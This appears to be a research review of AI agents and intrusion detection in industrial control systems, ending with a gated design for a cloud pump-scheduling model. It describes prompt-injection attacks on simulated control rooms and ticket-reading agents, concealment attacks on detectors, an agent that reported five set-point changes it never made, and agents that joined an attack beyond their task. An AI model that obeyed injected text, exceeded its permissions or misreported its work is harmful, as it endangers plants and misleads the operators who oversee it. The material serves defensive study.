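*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a control room under attack. It simulates a nuclear plant in text, with five copies of a language model acting as the operators. An attacker sends up to ten messages, posing for example as a regulator, a manager or a vendor, and succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against each of four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded, depending on the model. No attack defeated all four models, but a third defeated at least one.

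The recorded attacks may understate the danger. When the researchers generated new attacks for two of the models, 23.7% succeeded against one and 37.5% against the other, although these sessions also differed from the recorded ones in other ways. Adding a model as a safety adviser reduced successful attacks in some cases and increased them in others. In one configuration, it cut the attack success rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%, because the Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors.

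The simulation suggests that a safety adviser built on a language model needs testing with the exact model the plant will use. It is too abstract to show how a real reactor would respond, and it used fairly small models.

There is less evidence from tests on other kinds of equipment. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found that injected text made simulated robot teams complete fewer tasks and carry out actions the attacker wanted, sometimes by spreading from one robot to its teammates. *TwinGridShield* (2026) reports that 84.2% of the actions an agent proposed for the power grid were unsafe, but the agent used a random generator in place of a language model, so the figure doesn't measure how easily a real model is misled. No published experiment appears to have tried prompt injection on an agent connected to a working plant.

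### The confused deputy

Prompt injection defeats identity checks through the confused-deputy problem, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) traces to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A deputy is a program with its own authority. In Hardy's example, a compiler was allowed to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

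An AI agent can be misled in the same way. Suppose the maintenance agent is allowed to read tickets and adjust the hill tank's target level. An engineer asks it to summarise the week's tickets. One ticket contains an outsider's request to set the target to two metres, and the agent sends the command. The town may then run short of water in the evening.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the agent's certificate valid? | Yes |
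| Did anyone alter the command on its way to the PLC? | No |
| May this agent change the target level? | Yes |
| Is two metres within the PLC's limits? | Yes |
| Did the engineer want this change? | No, but nothing in the command shows it |

The command passes every check the plant can make. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar request in a chain of agents. The first agent is only allowed to summarise invoices, but it forwards an instruction from an email to a second agent that can make payments, without including the read-only restriction. The payment system can verify who called it, but it cannot verify that an outsider's text caused the call.

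This is the main limit of identity-based security for agents. An intruder who hijacks the SCADA server can also send authorised commands, but has to break into the server first. An outsider may be able to hijack an agent without a login, by getting text into something the agent reads.

Signatures can help protect the agent's inputs. A host that accepts only manuals signed by the vendor would reject an altered copy, and signed messages would expose someone posing as a manager. In the simulated nuclear control room, messages claiming false authority were the most successful type of newly generated attack. But a signature does not show whether a genuine contractor's ticket contains harmful text, perhaps copied from an email. Narrow permissions and limits on the agent's commands still matter because they restrict what a misled agent can do.

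People can also be confused deputies. A convincing phone call may persuade an operator to change a set point, but the operator can call back or ask a colleague. By contrast, an agent may read hundreds of tickets a day and act on one within seconds.

### Mistakes without an attacker

The best evidence of how agents behave on real equipment comes from *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026). Joo and Kim let language models change set points on an air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber and is controlled by a commercial PLC. In each run, the agent had to bring either the humidity or the temperature into a target range, and it succeeded in 12 of 14.

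Separate software checked the agents' commands and refused 25 of 61. Fifteen of these would have changed a set point that was off limits for that run, and nine would have exceeded the total change allowed. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which set point they could use, so some refusals were inevitable. In 11 of the 15, the agents were following sensible advice in the plant's own instructions to adjust the chilled-water temperature together with another setting.

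The agents' reports were more worrying, because in at least four runs an agent described changes it had not made. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant. When it noticed that the set point had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on these reports would have had a false picture of the process, even though no unsafe command got through. The control system's own record of commands is the reliable account of what an agent did.

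CISA warns that such invented answers can lead to unsafe conditions and equipment damage. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) found made-up equipment numbers and sensor readings among the failures of maintenance agents. It attributes many of them to having the model count and look up records itself, tasks that an ordinary database query does reliably.

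Agents have also acted beyond their assigned limits in evaluations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that tries to correct overloads and other violations in simulated grids. The agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations from 497 to 237. It repaired 61.5% of cases on a 14-bus grid but only 23.1% on a 57-bus grid, and real grids are far larger. The researchers checked each repair by rerunning the simulation, so these results do not rely on the agent's own reports of success.

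### Programs for PLCs

Language models can also write the control programs that PLCs run. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, tested this on 100 tasks with simulated machinery. Easy tasks involved a single function, medium ones several steps of one job, and hard ones independent jobs that shared equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced these results:

| Difficulty | Moving machinery: success | Moving machinery: safety violations | Handling workpieces: success | Handling workpieces: safety violations |
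|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

A typical error is to wait a fixed time for a gripper to close and then raise the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece. Newer models may do better on the hard tasks, but automatic checking did not consistently improve results in four systems that had GPT-5.5 write programs and then verify them. In one case, the program and its tests were based on the same misunderstanding of a sensor, so the program passed the tests but could never finish the job.

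Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared AI-written programs with correct ones after every PLC cycle. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Some errors lasted only a few cycles. Of 157 faulty programs that the researchers examined more closely, 98 gave the right outputs at the end of the test, so an engineer who checked only the final state would have missed the faults.

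A digital signature would not catch these errors either, because an engineer may sign a program that compiles and appears to work.

### Cloud connections and engineering data

Many of the strongest models run only in their developers' data centres, and CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It warns that AI can add attack paths reachable from the internet. It advises owners to ask vendors whether a product can work on site without a constant connection, and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

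Restricting an agent to outbound connections does not make it safe if its tools can send commands to the plant. Suppose the water company's firewall lets the host contact a cloud model but blocks all connections from outside. The model's replies still come back through the permitted connection, and the host carries out the tool calls in them, so anyone who took over the cloud service could send commands to the plant. If the host had no tools and only displayed text, the same intruder could mislead an operator but not write to a PLC.

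Data that leaves the plant is a separate risk. CISA gives priority to engineering data such as network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic, because it stays useful to attackers for years. Sensor readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain information about them much longer. An engineer who pastes a control program into a public chatbot to find a bug may be sharing all the conditions under which the plant's pumps stop. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) also lists designs, source code and maintenance logs among the material that industrial language models could leak.

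An agent may also hand the data over itself. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes an attack in which a web page contains instructions that lead an agent to send private data to an outside address. The agent uses its normal permission to open web pages, so this is the confused-deputy problem again. An agent that can read engineering files is much safer if it cannot also contact arbitrary websites.

### Measured benefits

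Joo and Kim also provide some of the best evidence for these tools. They tested four models on nine tasks based on the plant's past records, with and without a written description of the plant that included known sensor faults and lessons from earlier incidents. With the description, the share of attempts that avoided the most tempting mistake rose from 60.5% to 80.2%. A model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on site, scored higher with the description than a model about 80 times its size did without it. A company may therefore be able to avoid some of the cloud risks by carefully describing its equipment to a small on-site model.

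The description had to be in the prompt because the models searched the operating journal in only 4 of the 80 diagnosis attempts in which they could. Liang and Sin (2026) similarly found, in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, that reliable tool use mattered more than model size.

Evidence from working sites comes mostly from vendors. NVIDIA's *AI Copilot Keeps Berkeley's X-Ray Particle Accelerator on Track* says that an assistant in a US laboratory's control room cut the effort of preparing an experiment by a factor of 100. According to Payne (2026), in *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*, Honeywell reports that its assistant, which Chevron and TotalEnergies tried out, predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average. Ten minutes is enough to start a second pump, but the announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Conventional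 machine learning can also make such forecasts.

The chemical company Dow, a customer rather than a vendor, was less impressed. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, a Dow specialist describes mixed results from a trial of a process control assistant. Experienced engineers learned little from it beyond what their existing screens showed, and Dow had not given it to operators because it cost too much for the value it delivered. The specialist thought operators and newer engineers might benefit most, but they are also the least likely to notice when its answers are wrong.

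## How well does machine learning detect intrusions in control networks?

Commands from a hijacked SCADA server or a misled AI agent can pass every identity check. Zero trust therefore also calls for continuous monitoring, which can catch misuse if it makes the network or the physical process behave unusually. Machine learning is a popular way to detect such behavior. *GeCos Replacing Experts*, by Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, reports that researchers published 5 detectors for industrial systems in 2008 and over 130 in 2021.

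### Learned baselines and written specifications

CISA distinguishes two approaches. In baseline-based detection, a statistical model learns from a period of normal operation and raises an alarm when new data differ too much from it. In specification-based detection, engineers write down what the system may do, and software reports everything else. At the water company, the model might flag a pump that starts at an odd hour. Engineers might specify that only the SCADA server may write to register 40, and that the hill tank cannot fill while the pumps are off.

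Both approaches benefit from a plant's regularity. An office laptop contacts new websites every day, but a SCADA server may send the same few requests to the same PLCs for years, so a new sender or an unfamiliar command stands out. Physical laws also limit the values that measurements can take. Message timing can help too. If a device suddenly seems to send messages too often, an impostor may be using its address.

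Timing can also change for harmless reasons. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) describes a simulation that replaced a plant's cables with wireless links. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that the intervals between messages varied by less than 0.5 milliseconds on the cables and by more than 1.4 milliseconds on a disturbed wireless channel. The larger variation is enough to set off false alarms in detectors that expect steady timing.

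A baseline reflects only the conditions that occurred during its learning period. If the water company records data from March to May, the detector may raise false alarms during the first summer drought or the yearly tank cleaning. CISA advises choosing a period that covers all operating modes and adding fixed rules for rare but dangerous commands, such as one that disables a component.

A specification needs no learning period, but somebody has to write it. According to Wolsing and colleagues, experts from Singapore's water agency worked for months on a mathematical model of one small test plant and failed to complete it. Wolsing and colleagues therefore built GeCo, a detector that learns from data but produces equations an engineer can read. For one tank in that plant, it found:

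next level = current level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

The level is in millimetres and each step is one second. This is the same kind of balance check as for the hill tank, except that software worked out the numbers. GeCo compares each prediction with the next reading and adds up the errors, after subtracting an allowance for ordinary noise from each. Suppose an attacker raises the level reading by an extra millimetre every second. If the allowance is 0.4 millimetres and the alarm sounds at a total of 9, the total grows by 0.6 a second and the alarm sounds after 15 seconds, although no single error is large.

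### The SWaT testbed

The test plant is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *PhaseNet++* (2026) describes it as a realistic six-stage plant with PLCs, chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. Researchers recorded 51 sensors and actuators during seven days of normal operation, then attacked the plant over several more days. *SRLR* (2025) reports 449,919 samples from those later days, about 12% of them taken during an attack. The 36 attacks include falsifying tank levels and forcing a pump to stay off.

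Researchers also often use three similar datasets: WADI, from a water distribution testbed at the same university; HAI, from another industrial testbed; and BATADAL, from a simulated water network.

Most studies score every second separately. Recall is the share of attacked seconds that the detector flags, precision is the share of flagged seconds that were really under attack, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). On SWaT, a single attack accounts for ten of the roughly 15 attacked hours, so a detector that found only that attack and raised no false alarms would have a recall of about 0.66 and an F1 of about 0.79.

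### How random guesses score 0.96

Many studies have also used a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every second of an attack as detected if the detector flags even one. This is partly reasonable, since one alarm may be enough to alert an operator. But under this rule a lucky hit can add hundreds of correct seconds to the score, while a false alarm adds only one wrong second.

Suppose a recording lasts 100,000 seconds and contains 20 attacks of ten minutes each. A useless detector flags 1% of all seconds at random. Its chance of hitting a particular attack at least once is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%, so on average it scores:

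| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked seconds counted as found | 120 of 12,000 | 11,971 of 12,000 |
| Normal seconds flagged | 880 | 880 |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| Recall | 1% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Siwon Kim and colleagues exposed the flaw in 2022. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, then scored published detectors both ways on SWaT. Their results include:

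| Method | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep learning) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| MERLIN (search for unusual sequences) | 0.934 | 0.217 |
| GDN (deep learning) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.895 | 0.833 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat every real method. Without it, neither random scores nor MERLIN do better than a detector that flags every second of data. The best result came from principal component analysis, a century-old technique that finds the main linear relationships between sensors and flags readings that break them. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a simple linear model to imitate GDN, and its F1 was 0.808, almost the same as GDN's.

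Even the scores in the right-hand column are inflated, because Sarfraz and colleagues followed the usual practice of using the correct answers to choose each method's alarm threshold, which a plant cannot do. They consider SWaT flawed and want researchers to stop using it as a benchmark. The ten-hour attack supports their case, since a method that detected only that attack would get about the same F1 as most of the deep-learning methods they tested.

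Newer scoring rules fix much of the problem. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on six datasets from outside industrial control and found that random scores could not exploit any of the rules in a single run. Some rules became easy to exploit when a researcher reported only the best of several attempts, and for one rule three attempts were enough. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions a vendor tried as well as which score it reports.

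### Results under stricter scoring

Wolsing and colleagues counted how many attacks each detector found and how many separate false alarms it raised, which is closer to what an operator experiences:

| Detector | SWaT: attacks found | SWaT: false alarms | HAI: attacks found | HAI: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 86.1% | 4 | 90.0% | 8 |
| SIMPLE (four basic checks) | 75.0% | 18 | 88.0% | 4 |
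| Invariant (learned logical rules) | 86.1% | 182 | 50.0% | 12 |
| Seq2SeqNN (neural network) | 75.0% | 36 | 26.0% | 14 |
| TABOR (learned state model) | 55.6% | 27 | 46.0% | 4 |
| PASAD (signal analysis) | 44.4% | 14 | 16.0% | 51 |

The comparison may favour GeCo, because its designers ran the tests and adjusted two of its settings for each dataset. However, with default settings, GeCo found all five attacks in data from a simulated chemical plant without a false alarm. It also did better on SWaT than rules written by experts, which found 52.8% of the attacks with three false alarms. The rules' alarms were about as reliable as GeCo's, but the rules covered less of the plant.

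SIMPLE's strong results agree with those of Sarfraz and colleagues. So far, complicated models have not performed well enough on these datasets to justify their added complexity. A language model did even worse. Help Net Security reports that it needed more memory than a 96-gigabyte computer had when it monitored the whole SWaT process, and that it raised alarms almost constantly when it monitored smaller parts.

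Changes in normal operation cause many of the failures. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied one scoring method to the prediction errors of five detectors. They set each alarm threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. On SWaT's later recording, four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of the normal seconds, while GeCo flagged 1.3%.

One remedy is to keep updating the baseline. This helped three detectors considerably on WADI, but on SWaT it could lead a detector to treat the ten-hour attack as normal. After updating, the chance that GeCo's errors gave a second under attack a higher score than a normal one fell from 89% to 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone should therefore check for an intruder before a detector relearns what is normal, just as with a forecasting model whose accuracy has drifted.

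Another option is to train a detector on examples of attacks. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested three such detectors on data from a gas pipeline testbed. One detected 97.8% of the messages that maliciously changed settings when its training data included such attacks, but only 2.2% when it did not. High scores for such detectors mostly show that they recognise the kinds of attack they were trained on.

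### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal seconds, it produces about 86 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are, which statisticians call the base rate. If p is the share of time under attack, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share is

r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

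Suppose the detector flags 80% of attacked seconds and each attack lasts ten minutes:

| How common attacks are | Attacked seconds flagged | Normal seconds flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of the time, as in SWaT (one day) | 8,294 | 76 | 99% |
| One attack a month | 480 | 2,591 | 16% |
| One attack a year | 480 | 31,535 | 1.5% |

The detector performs equally well in all three rows. It looks excellent on SWaT because the plant was under attack for an eighth of the recording, whereas a real water company may go for years without an attack. With one attack a year, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0015% for half of the alarms to be real.

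Software can reduce the work by grouping neighbouring seconds into one alarm. If false alarms come in runs of a minute, the last row amounts to about 526 incidents a year, or ten a week. But the real attack also becomes a single incident, so only one incident in 527 is real. GeCo raised four false alarms on SWaT in about five days, or roughly 280 a year if that rate held. An engineer could investigate that many, but might well stop taking them seriously before a real attack came.

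The false-alarm rate may also be higher than planned. Shi and colleagues set one threshold on the HAI data for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but the actual rate was 2.19%. At one decision a second, that is 1,892 false alarms a day instead of 432. A plant should therefore run a new detector silently for some months and count its alarms before anyone relies on it.

### Hiding an attack from the detector

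The results so far assume that attackers do nothing to avoid detection. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied attackers who try to evade a neural network trained to reproduce normal sensor readings. The network raises an alarm when it reproduces the current readings badly. The attacker, positioned between the PLCs and the SCADA server, disturbs the process and alters the readings on their way to the detector, which is a form of false data injection.

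Erba and colleagues tried three methods. The attacker could replay old readings, use full knowledge of the detector to search for harmless-looking values, or train a separate neural network that turns abnormal readings into normal ones. The last method needs recordings of normal traffic but no knowledge of the detector's settings. Recall fell as follows:

| Attacker's access | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
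|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors, replaying old readings | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, knowing the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, not knowing the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One PLC's sensors, knowing the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One PLC's sensors, seeing no others and not knowing the detector | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Replay became unreliable when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors, because the replayed values could contradict live readings from the others. On BATADAL, replay often raised more alarms than leaving the attack unconcealed. The other methods preserved the relationships between sensors. On WADI, an attacker who knew the detector could cut its recall to 0.12 by changing only 4 of 82 readings.

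The attacks also worked live on the WADI testbed. Erba and colleagues manipulated the testbed in five ways, and the detector detected four. When they concealed the same manipulations, with control of all the readings, it detected none. The detector had also raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, which is too many for everyday use.

Later results are mixed. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a study in which Zizzo and colleagues hid real SWaT attacks by falsifying fewer than 3 of 12 sensors on average. It also introduces an attack that leaves every value intact and alters only the times at which messages reach the detector. A signature that covers the value but not the time would not reveal this attack. By contrast, *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated attackers whose model of the plant was slightly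 wrong. In the example it presents, PASAD raised an alarm soon after the attack began.

Erba and colleagues say that authenticating all sensor signals would prevent their attack on readings in transit. An intruder on the computer that runs the detector could still carry out the attack there, so that computer needs the same protection as other critical servers.

### Should an alarm block access automatically?

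In office networks, security software often isolates suspicious computers automatically. Joseph proposes doing the same with network segments, using a detector's score to trigger the quarantine. CISA warns that isolation in a control network can disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents.

If the detector in the last row of the table cut off the pumping station at every incident it reported, it would do so 526 times a year because of false alarms and once because of a real intrusion. An intruder could also stop the pumps by triggering alarms that set off this automatic response.

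Blocking is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the harm of a wrong block, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is false. When 1.5% of alarms are real, the prevented harm must be more than about 66 times the harm of a wrong block. Delaying a contractor's login by an hour can meet that threshold, since a malicious control program could do great damage. Cutting operators off from a pump is much less likely to meet it.

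| Response | Example at the water company | Cost of a false alarm | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Show the suspicious reading and the equation it breaks | An engineer's time, and less trust in the next alarm | The detector |
| Restrict | Pause vendor sessions and program changes, but keep polling and operators' commands running | A delayed job | The detector, if the restriction expires and operators can lift it |
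| Isolate | Disconnect the pumping station from the control room | Operators lose sight and control of the pumps | An authorised person who knows the state of the process |

Restricting access based on a detector's score fits well with zero trust, because the policy engine can use the score as one more input when someone requests access. Fixed rules are a better basis for automatic blocking, because engineers can test them in advance, whereas no test can show how a learned model will score a situation unlike any in its training data. For example, a firewall that rejects a target level of nine metres for an eight-metre tank will make few mistakes.

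Staff still have to isolate systems quickly when an attack is real, so CISA wants plants to decide in advance which systems can be disconnected, when, and by whom. Security staff and operators should also determine which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. As a less disruptive first step, CISA suggests "soft segmentation" at a carefully chosen boundary inside the network. The water company could let the shift supervisor cut the link to the office network immediately, because the pumps run without it. Disconnecting the pumping station from the hill tank could wait until someone is at the tank to report its level by phone.

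## How should an AI component be given identity, access and limits?

Monitoring may reveal a misbehaving AI component, but a plant can prevent much of the harm in advance. To do so, the plant needs to know which component sent a request, restrict what that component may request, and keep running when the component is wrong or unavailable.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and eight other agencies built their December 2025 guidance on four principles: understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, govern and test it, and build in oversight and failsafes. The second is probably the easiest to skip. Owners should consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing a newer, more complex one.

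If operators choose AI, CISA prefers that they push data out of the control network, or pass it through an intermediate server, so the AI system has no persistent connection into that network. Operators should send only the values or summaries the model needs.

The agencies also want logs to give each AI component its own identity, separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. If a model uses the SCADA server's account, an investigator cannot tell whether the model or an operator lowered a target level. Owners should list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and record each component's inputs and outputs.

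People remain responsible for safety. Where AI changes control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in. Owners should also decide in advance how poor the AI's output may become before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

According to CISA, language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false answers. It is less clear whether a pump schedule counts as a safety decision. The schedule is normally a question of electricity costs, but it becomes a safety matter if it empties a tank that firefighters rely on. An owner can separate cost decisions from safety decisions by fixing safe tank levels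 in rules that no model can change.

The guidance sets out principles, and its examples are about predictive maintenance, where the model only reads data. It leaves owners to work out how to send a model's proposals back to the plant.

### A pump schedule from the cloud

Imagine that the water company with the hill tank hires a vendor whose cloud model plans its pumping. Every evening, the model proposes 24 hourly target levels for the next day, so that the pumps do most of their work when electricity is cheap. The design and its figures are fictional:

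1. The historian sends a copy of the tank levels, flows and pump states out through a data diode. Control programs and network diagrams stay inside, because the model does not need them.
2. In the vendor's cloud, a loading program checks the model file. The model then calculates the schedule.
3. The vendor's service signs the schedule and delivers it to a server in the buffer zone between the office and control networks.
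4. A policy enforcement point collects the schedule at a set time and checks it against fixed rules.
5. An operator sees the schedule on the SCADA screen and accepts or rejects it.
6. The SCADA server writes each hour's target to register 40 of the pumping station's PLC.
7. The PLC runs the pumps to meet the target. Two float switches in the tank, with their own cable to the pump controls, stop the pumps at 7.5 metres and start one at 2.5 metres, whatever the target is.

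The model can submit a schedule, but only the SCADA server can write to the PLC, and only after an operator has approved the schedule. The approval applies to the hash of that schedule, so nobody can change the numbers afterwards.

### Identifying the service and the model file

A private key stored in a model file would not stay secret, so the certificate belongs to the service that runs the model. The water company's own certificate authority issues each certificate for 24 hours and only for signing schedules. A thief who copies the key at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average. If a renewal fails, no schedule arrives, but the pumps can run without one.

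Because this certificate does not identify the model the service is running, the vendor also signs a short record containing the model file's hash, its version number, and where and when the vendor trained it. Before each start, the loading program calculates the file's hash, compares it with the record, and checks the vendor's signature. As with firmware, it also rejects versions older than the last approved one. The service includes the hash in every schedule, so the company's logs show which model version produced each one.

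The loading program runs on the vendor's computers, so the company has to trust that the check took place. Some servers contain a chip that can sign a statement of which software the machine started, and the company could require the vendor to provide that statement.

CISA also tells owners to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, and for details such as where the AI models are hosted. If researchers find a flaw in a software library, the company can use the list to check whether its scheduling service uses that library. The minimum contents of the list are the same for AI as for other software, although a G7 working group has discussed additional entries. For the pump model, useful additions would be the sources of its training data and any ready-made model the vendor started from. Suppliers of older equipment rarely provide such lists, according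 to CISA's zero-trust guide.

Before approving the hash of each new version of the model, the company should also run that version on a set of past days, including public holidays and droughts, because a bill of materials and a signature don't show whether the model makes good schedules.

### What the enforcement point checks

The rules are simple enough for an engineer to test every one of them:

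| Check | Rule | Example of a rejected schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Valid certificate for the scheduling service and correct signature | Signed with last week's certificate |
| Freshness | Less than 30 minutes old, with a serial number not used before | A copy of last Tuesday's schedule |
| Data point | Register 40 only | Also switches off the high-level alarm |
| Range | 300 to 650 centimetres | Sets a target of 900 |
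| Rate of change | At most 30 centimetres from one hour to the next | Drops from 600 to 400 in an hour |
| State of the plant | No maintenance on the tank, and no recent manual change by an operator | Arrives while a crew is cleaning the tank |

The rate limit follows from the size of the tank and the town's water use. The town uses 60 cubic metres an hour and the tank's floor area is 200 square metres, so with the pumps off the level falls by 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3 metres an hour. The equipment could not keep up with a faster change in the target. Permitted steps can still add up. Ten steps of 30 centimetres lower the target from six metres to three, where only the range limit prevents a further fall.

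Joo and Kim used a similar sequence of checks when their language-model agents changed set points on a real air-handling plant. Their software checked whether the set point was on the allowed list, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently written to the plant. It then limited the size of each step and the total change, and required a wait between changes. After writing a value, it read the value back.

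Some requests are safe in one plant state and dangerous in another. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a prototype for a single water tank that accepts a request to close the inlet valve only if the water level is above the midpoint between its upper and lower thresholds. A fixed range of allowed valve positions would not be enough for this check, because "closed" is always a valid position.

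Badly placed limits also cause problems. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes a simulated distillation column for which a language model could propose new set points every five minutes. A rule-based gate corrected 318 harmful proposals. But in one set of runs, 534 of its 590 interventions occurred because the normal operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a well-behaved operating point was unworkable. The water company therefore sets its usual maximum target at 6 metres, below the limit of 6.5.

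Rules can also omit a relevant condition. Islam, Yao and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, simulated a small city's water network for a week. A learned model proposed pump settings, and a rule-based supervisor could override them. The supervisor raised the share of time that tanks spent within their safe range from 76% to 85%. But in one tank the share fell from 98% to 83%, because the rules used only the level of a second tank filled by the same pumps.

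In the study by Islam and colleagues, the normalised cost measure rose from 0.168 to 0.218, an increase of about 30% that they call modest. Their supervisor cannot replace interlocks, because levels were still outside the safe range 15% of the time.

### Running without the model

The company's fallback is the fixed schedule it used before it bought the model, which fills the tank to six metres overnight and lets it fall to no less than four and a half during the day. The SCADA server returns to this schedule if no confirmed proposal arrives by 11 p.m., or if the measured level drifts more than half a metre from the target. If the server kept the model's last target instead, which would be easier to program, a target of three metres would keep the tank at that level throughout the outage.

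NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, includes similar functions in NE 194, its recommendation for connecting outside optimisation software to a control system. A watchdog checks whether the software is still available. Validity checks cover limit values, rates of change and "freeze times", presumably how long a value may stay unchanged before the control system treats it as invalid. A defined procedure hands over write access when operators switch the software on, and fallback logic takes over when they switch it off.

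The fallback needs regular use. If the company runs one day a month without the model, operators keep their skills, and engineers find out whether the old schedule still suits a town that has grown since they wrote it.

### Four failures

Someone who steals the vendor's credentials can log in to its cloud account and send schedules through the genuine service, so the signatures are valid. The account gives no access to the control network, because vendors who program PLCs need a different login and must go through the jump host. The enforcement point rejects a target of nine metres or any write to another register.

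The thief can still submit poor schedules that obey every rule. A schedule could run the pumps when electricity is most expensive, or keep the tank at three metres before the evening peak. At that level the tank holds 600 cubic metres, enough for ten hours of normal demand, compared with twenty hours at six metres. This leaves less water in reserve if a pump fails or a large fire breaks out. An alert operator might notice the low evening level and reject the schedule. The thief can also read all the data that the plant has sent to the cloud, and checking the proposals that come back does not prevent this.

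If someone falsifies the sensor reading by tampering with the sensor's wire, the PLC keeps signing a level of 4.2 metres, and both the model and the operator rely on it. Checks on the schedule do not help, because a target of six metres is reasonable. The pumps keep running, and the real level rises by 20 centimetres an hour.

This attack would work just as well without AI. Comparing the flows with the level should reveal the error within a few hours. If nobody acts on it, the upper float switch stops the pumps at 7.5 metres, after about 16.5 hours. An overflow is still possible if the intruder also disables the float switch, so the switch's cable should not run through the PLC's cabinet.

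The scheduling model takes in only numbers, so it cannot follow injected text instructions. But the vendor might add a language model that reads maintenance tickets to check which pumps are available and writes a short explanation for the operator. If a ticket contains a fake approval for a target of two metres, the range check rejects the resulting schedule.

A ticket that falsely lists pump 2 as under repair until Friday is harder to deal with, because the resulting schedule is valid but unnecessarily cautious or expensive. The language model's explanation would also sound convincing. The company can prevent this by taking the pumps' status from the SCADA system and leaving the tickets out. It should also show operators its own measurements next to the model's explanation.

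An attacker who can write to the vendor's storage replaces the model with an altered one. The loading program detects that the hash does not match and does not start the model, so the company returns to its fixed schedule. The check does not stop an altered model if the attacker has stolen the vendor's signing key, altered the training data before the vendor signed the model, or taken over the computer that performs the check. The company's tests on past days may then expose the altered model, but not if the fault appears only in conditions that the tests leave out. In that case the attacker, much like the thief with the vendor's login, can send any schedule within the limits.

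### Does confirmation become routine approval?

Overreliance probably weakens human confirmation, at least in part. An operator who has accepted 300 sensible schedules in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely. CISA warns about overreliance but still recommends human confirmation, and does not fully resolve the tension.

The company can make careful checking easier by asking operators to confirm one schedule a day, which means 365 decisions a year instead of the 8,760 needed to confirm every hourly change. The screen can compare each schedule with those of similar days and show the lowest level the schedule would produce. Managers can also measure operators' attention by inserting a bad schedule about once a month, marked so that the SCADA server will never carry it out. If operators confirm most of these test schedules, confirmation offers little protection.

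If the range check and the float switches work, none of the four failures would make the tank overflow or run dry, even if the operator accepted everything. The operator mainly protects against schedules that are permitted but unwise. It is reasonable to give that job, but not the job of preventing overflow, to a person who will sometimes be inattentive.

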